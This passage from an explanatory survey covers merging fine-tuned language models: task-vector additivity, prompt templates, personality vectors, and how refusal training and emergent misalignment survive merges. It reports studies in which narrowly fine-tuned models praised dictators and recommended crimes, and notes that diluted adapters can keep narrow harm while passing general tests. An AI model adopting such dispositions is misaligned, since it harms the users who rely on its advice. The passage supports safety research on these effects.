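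The interaction is harder to distinguish from curvature along the individual vectors if the two vectors point in similar directions. If b equals a, the interaction is the curvature along a.

Dividing by the distance from the base model leaves a ratio that still depends on the lengths of the vectors. For short vectors, the interaction in the logits grows with the square of the scaling coefficient, and the divergence grows with the square of the interaction. The numerator therefore grows with the fourth power of the coefficient and the denominator with the second, so halving both vectors cuts the ratio to about a quarter. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues rescaled all task vectors to the same length, which means the models they compared differ slightly from the ones they trained.

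### Results for different prompts

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on 3,000 examples each of mathematics, programming, general instructions and safe responses, with three random seeds per task. They tested each merge on 60 prompts of each type and measured only the first token of the answer. The main comparison was between two pairs that share the same code adapter:

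| Prompts | Ratio, code and math | Ratio, code and safety | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 (0.0 to 4.1) |

The same two merges differ clearly on code prompts but hardly at all on mathematics, so whether code and safety vectors combine additively depends on the input.

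On math prompts, the interaction was 2.4 times as large for code and safety as for code and math, but the distance from the base was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratio of interaction to distance was nearly the same. On code prompts, the interaction was 4.7 times as large and the distance only 1.4 times as large, so the ratio was higher for code and safety.

The near-zero result for mathematics also depends on measuring a single token. In a separate test on public problems, the researchers gave the models reference answers and compared the predictions at every token. The difference was 3.7 points for code and 1.9 points for mathematics (interval 0.9 to 2.9).

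The difference on code prompts persisted in every other model tested, at 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Full fine-tuning of the 0.5B model gave a difference of 4.4 points, so the effect does not come only from the LoRA format. The difference had the same sign for all three seeds each time, but three seeds are too few to estimate how much results vary between training runs.

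For comparison, a random direction of the same length combined with the code vectors in an almost perfectly additive way, with a ratio of 0.1% to 0.5%. Two code vectors from different seeds had a ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, slightly higher than the ratio for code and safety. The researchers had predicted a value near zero.

They suggest that adding two vectors for the same task doubles the movement along one direction, so the ratio includes curvature. This is unlikely to happen in weight space, because the task vectors were nearly orthogonal in their measurements. The average cosine similarity was only 0.018 higher between vectors for the same task than between vectors for different tasks. The doubling may instead happen in the outputs. Both copies have learned much the same responses, so the additive prediction doubles a shift in the logits that the real network may not double.

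A large ratio is therefore not a sign that two tasks conflict. Model soups average models trained on the same task, with a coefficient of ½ or less on each weight difference, and often work well.

### Predictions for unseen pairs

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which new pairs would interact most. Before training adapters for summarization and for English-to-French translation, they predicted that each would have a high ratio when paired with safety or instructions, a medium ratio with code, and a low ratio with mathematics. Comparing each of the four predicted high pairs with each of the two predicted low pairs gives eight comparisons.

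All eight predictions held when the researchers averaged the ratios over six types of prompt. The four high pairs had ratios of 9.4% to 16.6%, and the two low pairs had ratios of 6.1% and 8.5%. The high pairs were less distinct from the middle group, exceeding it in only five of eight comparisons.

The score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, because the pairs share adapters. Only one of the 12 distinct ways to assign the predicted levels to the four original tasks gives a perfect score, so the exact p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest this design could produce. The researchers also kept the predictions in their own dated files instead of registering them with an outside body.

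The predictions were always right on instruction, safety and summarization prompts. They were right in six of eight comparisons on translation prompts, four of eight on code and three of eight on mathematics. Knowing the tasks therefore helped predict the average ratio, but was no better than guessing on code and mathematics prompts.

### The effect of the prompt template

Developers often put a user's request inside a fixed template, such as a line that introduces an instruction followed by a heading for the response. Zhu and colleagues trained the adapters with one such template, Alpaca. They then gave the merged models 60 public programming problems with no template, in the Alpaca template, and in ChatML, a chat template not used to train the adapters.

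| Format of the same 60 problems | Difference between the two pairs, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No template | 6.9 (3.7 to 10.9) |
| Alpaca, used in training | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| ChatML, not used in training | 12.5 (7.7 to 20.9) |

The result contradicts their prediction that ChatML would reduce the difference too. They conclude that tests in the training template can miss interactions that appear in other formats, and recommend also testing merged models on plain prompts.

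In a follow-up study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) traced the effect to the ratio's denominator. The Alpaca template increased the divergence from the base about 13 times, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction stayed about the same or grew by up to 2.5 times. This is probably because the adapters learned to respond inside this template, so they change the outputs far more there. An interaction of similar size then becomes a small share of the total change.

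Other wordings had the same effect. Across three instruction templates, the denominator rose 11- to 35-fold, and the ratio fell in all 18 combinations of template, pair and seed. As a control, Zhu added text of the same length without an instruction. This increased the interaction and the distance from the base by similar amounts, so the ratio did not consistently fall. ChatML behaved like this control.

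The template therefore does not remove the interaction, and a low ratio in one format does not imply a low ratio in another. Even in the training template, the ratio rises as more task vectors are merged. With every coefficient at 1, it was 0.3% for two task vectors, 20% for four and 82% for six.

The explanation fits the measurements well, but both studies are recent preprints that share an author, models and much of their method. Nobody has independently replicated the template effect.

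### Additivity and the quality of a merge

Next-token probabilities are useful only if they help predict what the model goes on to do. Zhu and colleagues applied the four-model comparison to the share of programming problems that each model solved. On HumanEval+, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code and safety than for code and math, with an interval of −2.4 to 12.6. On MBPP+, it was 0.1 points smaller. Both results are compatible with no difference, but the HumanEval+ interval also includes a substantial one.

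Zhu then tested whether interactions cause bad merges. Adding six task vectors to Qwen2.5-1.5B with a coefficient of 1.5 lowered the code score from about 0.9 to between 0.19 and 0.67, depending on the seed. While the merged model ran, Zhu computed the interaction in its activations and removed it at every token. This gave scores of 0.25 to 0.39, lower than before for two of the three seeds.

The model stayed broken without the interaction, which suggests that most of the damage came from adding up the separate effects of six enlarged vectors. This can happen even in a linear model. The interaction may still matter somewhat, because removing only a quarter of it raised the code score in all three seeds. But the same edit made the single-task models' answers less likely under the merged model, and Zhu has no explanation for the mixed result.

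The interaction ratio is also a poor way to compare merging methods. In this six-task merge, TIES had the highest ratio, 0.93, but also the best code score, 0.84. Task arithmetic had a lower ratio, 0.64, and scored 0.42. When Zhu used the same additive prediction for four methods, their ratios were nearly identical even though their scores differed widely. The ranking was not reversed in a merge of three task vectors on Qwen2.5-7B.

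Zhu and colleagues' test of TIES shows one reason for the mismatch. TIES moved the weights only 40% to 70% as far as the plain sum did, so adding the full effects predicts too large a change. The gap between prediction and result was 1.4 to 7 times as large as for plain addition. Most of that gap comes from the different merging rule, not from a failure of the two effects to add.

### Predicting interaction from the weights

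The four-model comparison requires building and running every merge. Predicting the interaction from the task vectors alone, using their cosine similarity or rate of sign conflicts, would take much less compute.

There is little evidence that summaries of the weights can predict how two weight differences will interact. Zhu and colleagues report that such summaries failed to predict the interaction for unseen pairs. In the 1.5B model, vectors for the same task were slightly but detectably more similar than vectors for different tasks. They could not detect this pattern in the 0.5B model, yet the two pairs still differed by 6.2 points on code prompts.

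In the follow-up, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the interaction ratio across nine unseen pairs. With so few pairs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The size of the interaction inside the network correlated more strongly with the ratio, at 0.63 to 0.65, but measuring it already requires running all four models. The follow-up did not find a useful predictor, but one may still exist.

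Measuring sign conflicts is unlikely to add much to cosine similarity, because the conflict rate mostly reflects that similarity, as the section on TIES explained. Conflicts among only the largest changes could be more informative, but neither measure accounts for the curvature that the interaction depends on.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from weaker data. The study merged Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B adapters for different areas of knowledge, either by averaging the weight changes or by averaging their directions and combining their lengths separately. The two methods performed almost identically, and the angle between adapters only weakly predicted the merged model's accuracy. However, the merged models answered only about 0.5% (Llama) and 1.2% (Mistral) of the questions correctly, and scores this close to zero leave very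 little variation for any measure to predict.

The largest of these tests tried to predict merged accuracy rather than additivity. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two CLIP models separately on 20 image tasks. For each CLIP model, they merged all 190 pairs of fine-tuned versions with five methods. They computed 28 measures for each pair before merging and fitted a weighted sum of these measures to normalized accuracy after merging. They then tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

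The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and model. For task arithmetic it was 0.45 on ViT-B/16 and 0.62 on ViT-B/32, so the predictions accounted for roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in accuracy. No single measure was enough to predict accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one group of measures at a time:

| Measures removed | Change in average correlation, ViT-B/16 | Change in average correlation, ViT-B/32 |
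|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the loss | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Overlap between singular vectors | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Similarity of internal activations | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Angle, distance and relative length of task vectors | −0.008 | −0.013 |

The researchers used ten examples per task to estimate gradients, which measure how each model's loss responds to changes in its weights or inputs. Pairs of models with similar gradients merged better. The angle and length of the task vectors added almost nothing to the other measures, though those measures may already contain some of the same information.

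Pairs whose updates responded to similar input directions tended to merge better, with all five methods and in both models. This is surprising because TSV-Merge, which makes overlapping directions orthogonal, works well. One explanation is that related tasks share both input directions and useful features, so pairs with more overlap lose less performance when merged. Overlap could then predict a good merge even if it also causes some interference.

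Researchers also disagree about whether ease of merging is a property of a single model or of a pair. *Will it Merge?* (2026) treats it as a property of each update, scored by merging the update with many others and counting how often its knowledge survives. Zhou and colleagues object that the result depends on the partner and the merging method. Both could be partly right, since some updates may merge better than others on average but still fail with particular partners.

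In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose between three ways of merging two specialist language models with 7 billion weights. The system used differences between the models' outputs and internal activations, as well as the similarity of their weights. In 240 merges, plain averaging was best 96 times, interpolation along an arc 88 times and TIES 56 times. Averaged over tasks, the system's merges closed 65.0% of the gap between a model trained for another task and the specialist, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. Like the image study, this work predicts how well a merged model will perform. Such predictions can be useful, but they do not show whether the effects of the task vectors add or explain how they interact.

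## Merging models with trained dispositions

Dispositions are harder to combine than skills because two of them can both affect a model's answer to the same question. Some dispositions are also unintended side effects of training, so a merge can pass on a tendency that nobody has tested for.

### Personality vectors

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B ten times, once for a high level and once for a low level of each trait, using 10,000 dialogues each time. Subtracting the starting model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model gave ten personality vectors. They repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B.

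Each model's traits were measured by interviewing it with a standard 44-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human judges on a sample of 400 answers.

Single traits were easy to control. Sun and colleagues added one vector at a time with scaling coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, and the trait's score correlated with the coefficient at more than 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, almost the whole scale. Coefficients above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond its level in the fine-tuned model. With the vector for low agreeableness at a coefficient of 1, the model wrote that it was only interested in useful people, and at 2 it described the user as a pawn. Scores on a test of instruction following stayed about the same throughout.

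Combining all five traits worked less well. Each merged model received either the high or the low vector for every trait, which gives 32 combinations. All five vectors shared a coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation between coefficients and scores averaged 0.58. Adding DARE raised it to 0.65, while TIES made no difference on Llama and lowered the correlation on Qwen from 0.55 to 0.31. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83 on Llama, higher than any merge.

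Sun and colleagues blame overlap between the vectors. They report cosine similarities above 0.3 among the ten vectors, whereas most task vectors in earlier sections were nearly orthogonal. All ten models had learned the same dataset's chat style, so their vectors probably share a part that has little to do with any one trait.

When vectors are added, a part they all share grows faster than the parts specific to each. Suppose five vectors have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, all of it due to one shared part. That part accounts for 30% of each vector's squared length but 68% of the squared length of their sum. This could explain why instruction following declined when the five coefficients added up to more than 2.0.

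The drop from 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates the interference, because the two tests used different ranges of coefficients. Counting low-trait vectors as negative, the coefficients ran from −2 to 2 for single traits but only from −0.4 to 0.4 for five traits. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes. If scores rose linearly with the coefficient and the noise stayed the same, the narrower range would reduce a correlation of 0.95 to 0.57. The range's actual effect is probably smaller, since scores level off near the ends of a five-point scale. A fairer test would compare single traits and combinations at the same coefficients.

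### Subtracting a personality vector

Subtraction shows the shared part more clearly. Sun and colleagues subtracted each vector from the starting model with a coefficient of 1:

| Trait | Starting model | Trained high | Trained low | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
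| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

They conclude that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but in their table all five scores fell below those of the starting model. The scores fell less than they did after subtracting the high-trait vectors, so the vectors do contain information about the traits.

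Averaged over the five traits, subtracting a high vector lowered the score by 1.44 points and subtracting a low one lowered it by 0.55. This amounts to a shared drop of about 1.0 points, plus a trait effect of about 0.45 points in either direction. The shared drop was more than twice as large as the intended effect. The edited models often described themselves as AIs without feelings, which suggests that subtraction also made them less likely to talk like a person. A contrastive weight vector, made by subtracting the low vector from the high one, would cancel much of this shared part.

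Personality vectors also worked in models fine-tuned for other purposes. Sun and colleagues added 0.6 times the task vector of a role-playing model to 1.4 times a personality vector. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score of a model playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. The vectors were trained on English dialogues, but they also shifted the traits of Korean and Chinese versions of Llama in the intended directions. These results show that a disposition can persist when its vector is combined with another task vector, though the personality vector's coefficient was more than twice as large.

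### Emergent misalignment

The personality models had learned traits that their training data showed directly. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on examples that are harmful in one narrow way becomes harmful in many other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues discovered the effect. After they fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

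When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain it. One explanation is that the model learns from the examples what kind of author to imitate, and a reckless author would be reckless on other subjects too.

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. Nadaf cites later work in which it largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models, and other work in which it depended on the fine-tuning method. The merging experiments below, by Zhou and Rodolà and by Nadaf, used only LoRA adapters, on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Merging fully fine-tuned models, or much larger ones, could give different results.

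### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what happens to emergent misalignment when models are merged. They used two published adapters for each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. One adapter was trained to give bad medical advice and the other to give risky financial advice, and both made the model broadly misaligned. They measured misalignment as the share of coherent answers that a second language model rated as misaligned.

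Each merge replaced a share m of one adapter with another:

merged update = (1 − m) × original adapter + m × second adapter

For mixes with a benign adapter, Zhou and Rodolà first rescaled the benign one to the same length as the original in each part of the network. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained for different values of m:

| Model and second adapter | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
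|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging the two misaligned adapters kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment. An equal mix with a benign adapter left no more than 1%.

The baselines differ, but this does not change the conclusion. For two misaligned adapters, 100% means the weighted average of their separate scores. For the benign mixes, it appears to mean the score of the undiluted misaligned adapter, because other results in the paper use that baseline and give the same figure for Qwen with a 40% benign share. That mix kept only 10% of the misalignment, but would have kept 60% if misalignment fell in proportion to the misaligned adapter's share.

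A simple model can account for both results. Suppose the medical update is s + a and the financial update is s + b, where s produces the broad misalignment and a and b are specific to their subjects. An equal mix of the two gives

½(s + a) + ½(s + b) = s + ½a + ½b

The shared part s keeps its full strength. If the second adapter is benign, the mix contains only ½s, which is evidently too little to produce much broad misalignment. The same arithmetic may have caused trouble for personality vectors, where adding several vectors strengthened what they had in common.

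Nadaf compared three published misaligned adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They shifted the model's internal activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. This is some evidence that the adapters have a shared effect inside the network, although they could produce it through different weight changes.

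### Broad misalignment fades before the narrow harm

Diluting a misaligned adapter weakens both the harm it was trained to do and the broader misalignment, but usually at different rates. To compare the two, Zhou and Rodolà asked eight general questions, along with versions of them tailored to the adapter's subject. For example, a question about making money quickly became the same question asked by a doctor. The medical versions came with the published adapters, and Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial ones.

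Across four adapters, each tested at seven levels of dilution, the model kept significantly more of the narrow behavior than of the broad one in 22 of 28 cases. The reverse never happened. With 40% of a benign adapter mixed into Qwen's medical adapter, 37% of the narrow harm remained but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Most of the six unclear cases were at very light dilution, where neither behavior had changed much, or at heavy dilution, where both had nearly disappeared.

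The pattern also held with other benign partners. Tests of the two Llama models with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter added 28 cases, 22 of which showed a significant difference in the same direction. The gap varied a lot in size. When random adapters made up 25% of the mix, it was 29 points for Qwen's medical adapter and only one point for its financial adapter.

A developer who mixes an unfamiliar adapter with several benign ones might therefore test the result on general questions, find nothing wrong and release a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Tests on the adapter's subject would catch this, but the developer has to know or guess that subject.

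Zhou and Rodolà repeated the merges without rescaling the benign adapter. The mathematics adapter gave the same pattern as before, but a merge with only 10% of the retrieval adapter removed both the narrow harm and the broad misalignment. The outcome thus depends on what the benign adapter has learned and how strong its update is, as well as on its share of the merge.

The merging method mattered too. The table shows how much broad misalignment and narrow harm remained when the benign adapter had a 25% share:

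| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mix | 36% | 57% | 25% | 53% |
| DARE | 50% | 66% | 38% | 60% |
| TIES | 19% | 44% | 20% | 29% |
| TIES with DARE | 25% | 48% | 15% | 36% |

TIES removed more of both behaviors than the linear mix did. This makes it worse for preserving what an adapter learned, but here the adapter had learned something harmful. None of the four methods changed which behavior faded first.

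The difference in decay does not require conflict with the partner adapter. Zhou and Rodolà found the same order when they shrank the misaligned adapter without adding another one. When they kept only random subsets of an adapter's weight changes, the narrow behavior survived better in all 30 comparisons.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning pushes the model further toward harmful answers on the subject it was trained on than on other subjects. A smaller update might then still produce harmful medical advice, but no longer produce harmful answers elsewhere. The judge's cutoff for calling an answer misaligned could make such a gradual decline look more abrupt, as the previous section explained for accuracy. When Zhou and Rodolà recalculated the results with several cutoffs, the narrow behavior never faded significantly faster than the broad one.

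### A capability that neither parent had

The adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged already showed strong broad misalignment. Their other experiment examined an ability that appeared only after joint training. It used activation oracles, LoRA adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One published oracle had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about hidden system prompts, and a joint oracle had learned both tasks.

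Zhou and Rodolà then tested all three on a task that none had been trained on. Other researchers had fine-tuned a target model to conceal a secret word, and the oracle had to identify the word from that model's activations. The test excluded prompts where the base model already revealed the answer.

On Qwen3-8B, neither single-task oracle found the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, while the joint oracle found it 23.7% of the time. Zhou and Rodolà tried merging with weighted sums, with TIES, and by reconstructing the joint oracle's weights as closely as possible. The merged oracles found the word between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best one kept 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance performance at classifying activations, but only 53% of its accuracy on the secret word.

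Weighted sums of two task vectors can produce only some of the possible weight changes. Suppose a model has three weights, the two parent models have task vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training changes the weights by (1, 1, 2). Every weighted sum of the parents' task vectors leaves the third weight unchanged. The sum closest to the joint update is (1, 1, 0), which captures one third of the update's squared length (2 out of 6).

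For the real oracles, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the coefficients α and β that minimize

‖joint update − α × first parent − β × second parent‖²

The best combination captured 37% of the joint update's squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B. Allowing different coefficients in each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%.

Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the merges failed because of limited reach, noting that the parents' updates are nearly orthogonal. Orthogonality does not rule out interference, as earlier sections showed, but the accuracy figures are stronger evidence for their conclusion. Interference means losing something that a parent could do, and the best merge found the secret word more often than either parent. Neither parent had a single skill at the joint oracle's level, so even a merge that perfectly preserved both parents' abilities would not have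 inherited one.

Some of the missing 63% may be random variation between training runs, like the variation Khan and colleagues measured. Researchers could retrain the joint oracle, then measure how much of the retrained version the parents capture and how much the original joint oracle captures. This would help separate random variation from what the joint training taught.

Zhou and Rodolà tested what the missing part does. The closest combination of the parents scored 9.7% on the secret-word task, and the missing part alone scored zero. Gradually adding the missing part to the combination raised accuracy almost in a straight line to 23.7%. That final score is the joint oracle's by construction, because the two parts together are the joint oracle, but the steady rise shows that adding even some of the missing part helps.

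The effects here are also clearly non-additive. The base model scores zero on this test, so if the effects were additive, the two parts together would score 9.7%. The actual score is 14 points higher. The missing part therefore improves the oracle only in combination with what the parents learned, and is not a separate skill that someone could store as a task vector and add to any model.

### Summed adapters and joint training

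Nadaf compared merging with joint training for emergent misalignment. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful examples from four domains: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. He trained one adapter on an even mix of all four domains and four others on a single domain each, using the same amount of data from that domain as the mix contained. He then added the four single-domain adapters together at full strength, so the merged model and the jointly trained model used the same total amount of data.

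For each test question, Nadaf prepared one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, then calculated how much fine-tuning changed the logarithm of the probability that the model would give each answer. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. His main measure was the rise for the misaligned answers, averaged over 52 groups of questions. Because the model never has to write these answers, the measure can detect changes too small to affect the model's usual output, which counting misaligned answers would miss.

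The separate adapters raised this measure by 108.6 nats for code, 117.9 for medicine, 122.8 for finance and 122.9 for sports. If the effects were additive, the measure would rise by 472.2 nats in the merged model. It rose by 115.6, less than with three of the four adapters alone.

Such a large shortfall can occur even if the adapters don't cancel each other. One domain's data is enough to produce nearly the full rise, and cutting the code data to an eighth lowered the result only from 111.8 to 105.6 nats. The probability of an answer also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far its logarithm can rise. Four adapters that each make the same answers much more likely therefore cannot keep adding their full effects. This is an extreme case of the scale problem from the previous section.

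The limit doesn't explain why the merged model did worse than three of its parts. One possible reason is interference, which Nadaf notes is expected from the merging literature. Another is that adding four updates at full strength moves the weights too far in the directions they share. Nadaf did not adjust the coefficient, so the result does not show how well the best merge would do.

Nadaf therefore compared the merged model directly with the jointly trained one. As a further control, he trained an adapter on the same amount of harmless data from four domains. The changes from the starting model, in nats, were:

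| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmful adapters, summed | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on harmful data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Joint training on harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

On the main measure, joint training scored 12.6 nats higher than the summed adapters, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. Nadaf calls this gap an interaction between domains during training. It differs from the interaction between task vectors, which is the merged model's effect minus the sum of the adapters' separate effects and can have the opposite sign. Here that interaction was −356.6 nats, so merging the adapters gave far less than the sum of their effects.

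Nadaf's explanation is that harmful examples from several domains give the model stronger evidence that it should imitate a reckless author. Training on each domain separately never combines this evidence. But joint training and merging should produce different results even for ordinary skills, because only joint training can adjust to the other tasks as it goes.

Joint training on harmless data raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, almost as much as the summed harmful adapters did. Much of the change therefore has little to do with harm. Joint training on harmful data raised it by 13.0 nats more than the harmless data did, so the content of the examples made some difference. A sum of four harmless adapters would be a useful further control, because it would show whether joint training on harmless data has a similar advantage over merging.

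The advantage also depends on which answers are counted. Fine-tuning made the aligned answers more likely too, and joint training did this more than merging. Subtracting the rise for aligned answers leaves the summed adapters ahead by 9.2 nats. Nadaf chose the rise for misaligned answers as his main measure before the experiment, which protects against picking the more favorable result afterwards. But a model's behavior depends on how likely each answer becomes relative to the alternatives, and by that standard merging moved the model further toward misalignment than joint training did.

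The effect was also small, about a quarter of the 47 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful size. Among pairs of domains, finance and sports gave an advantage of 6.0 nats, while two pairs that included code gave none. Each of the four single-domain adapters came from only one training run.

Judged answers confirm that the harmful data caused misalignment, but they don't show that training on more domains made it worse. The jointly trained model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on harmless data. Single-domain adapters averaged 15.4%, but the difference from the joint model was not statistically reliable. Training on code and finance alone gave 41.0%.

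### Refusal and harmlessness after merging

Developers also train useful dispositions, such as refusing to help with harmful requests, which merging can weaken. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for a particular domain often weakens refusal too, so a specialist model may have lost some of its safety training before anyone merges it. A developer who tests only the merged model could then blame the merge for damage already present in one of the models that went into it.

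*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a benchmark for merged models, points out that standard merging methods are designed to preserve task performance and reduce interference, with no separate goal for alignment. It also cites work in which merging improved safety, so a merge does not always make a model less safe.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that one kind of safety training can survive a merge while another is lost. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. One learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The other learned to refuse harmful requests disguised by adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). All merges gave the two models equal weight:

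| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| TIES with DARE | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept almost all of the refusal behavior, including its side effect of refusing many harmless requests, but lost most of the grading behavior. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade.

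The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long in each layer. It came from about 262,000 training examples, compared with 9,000 for the grading vector. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the longer vector overwhelmed the shorter one. This explanation fits TIES especially well, because its sign vote gives larger changes more weight, and the refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of conflicts.

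Length does not seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, a plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly, and refusal fell to 58.8%. TIES with DARE did best at grading, with 20.0%, but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Averaging also halves the grading vector, which might destroy the skill on its own. Testing the grading vector alone at half strength would show how much of the loss comes from the refusal vector.

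The experiment also shows that dispositions differ in how well they survive merging. Averaging with the grading model kept most of the trained refusal, whereas an equal mix with a benign adapter removed nearly all emergent misalignment. The difference may come from the amount of training, model size or the use of full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, so it does not mean that good dispositions are generally more durable than bad ones. Choudhary and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which merging one misaligned model with aligned ones compromised safety.

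Counting refusals can also make a merged model look safer than it is. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that began by refusing a harmful request but then gave general strategies or parts of a procedure. A test that checks only the opening words would count such an answer as a refusal.

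## What interference shows about how skills are stored

Whether two task vectors add cleanly or interfere is not a reliable test of whether the network stores the two skills in separate weights. Tasks can interfere without sharing any weights, and can add exactly even when they share every weight.

### Interference without shared weights

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, ruled out shared weights by design. They divided CLIP's weights at random into eight equal sets and trained each of the eight image tasks from earlier sections on its own set. They then merged the models by task arithmetic and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

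| Weights trained for each task | Single-task accuracy | Accuracy after merging | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| A separate eighth | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

Merging removed almost the same share of accuracy in both cases, although models trained on separate weights cannot have sign conflicts. The tasks still interfered, probably because every layer contained weights from all eight sets, so each task's changes altered the activations that the other tasks relied on. The tasks might interfere less if the sets followed the network's structure, for example if each set consisted of whole neurons.

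The same experiment shows that interference can hide a skill without erasing it. Anyone who knows which weights belong to a task can keep that task's changes, undo the scaling coefficient and reset all other weights to their starting values. This exactly recovers the single-task model and its 89.8% accuracy. The researchers chose the list of weights at random before training, so the list cannot have supplied the skill. The merged weights must have contained all of it, even though the merged model performed the task badly.

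### Clean addition with shared weights

A model with two weights shows the opposite case. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. All inputs for task A are (1, 1), and all inputs for task B are (1, −1). For each task, the output must rise by 1.

| Update | Change in output on A | Change in output on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's update, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| B's update, (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
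| Sum, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The effects add exactly, although both tasks use both weights, with opposite signs on the second. The tasks stay separate because their inputs point in different directions.

Sharing knowledge between models can even protect it during merging. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) merged image classifiers that had learned specific cues as well as general object recognition. Knowledge common to both models survived averaging, while knowledge held by only one model faded quickly. Dilution is a likely reason, as it was for the merged misaligned adapters in the previous section.

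Interference also depends on the input. Zhu and colleagues found that code and safety vectors interacted more than code and math vectors did on code prompts, but not on math prompts. The merged weights were the same in both tests, so a single measurement of interference cannot show whether two skills occupy the same weights.

### Sign conflicts depend on the coordinates

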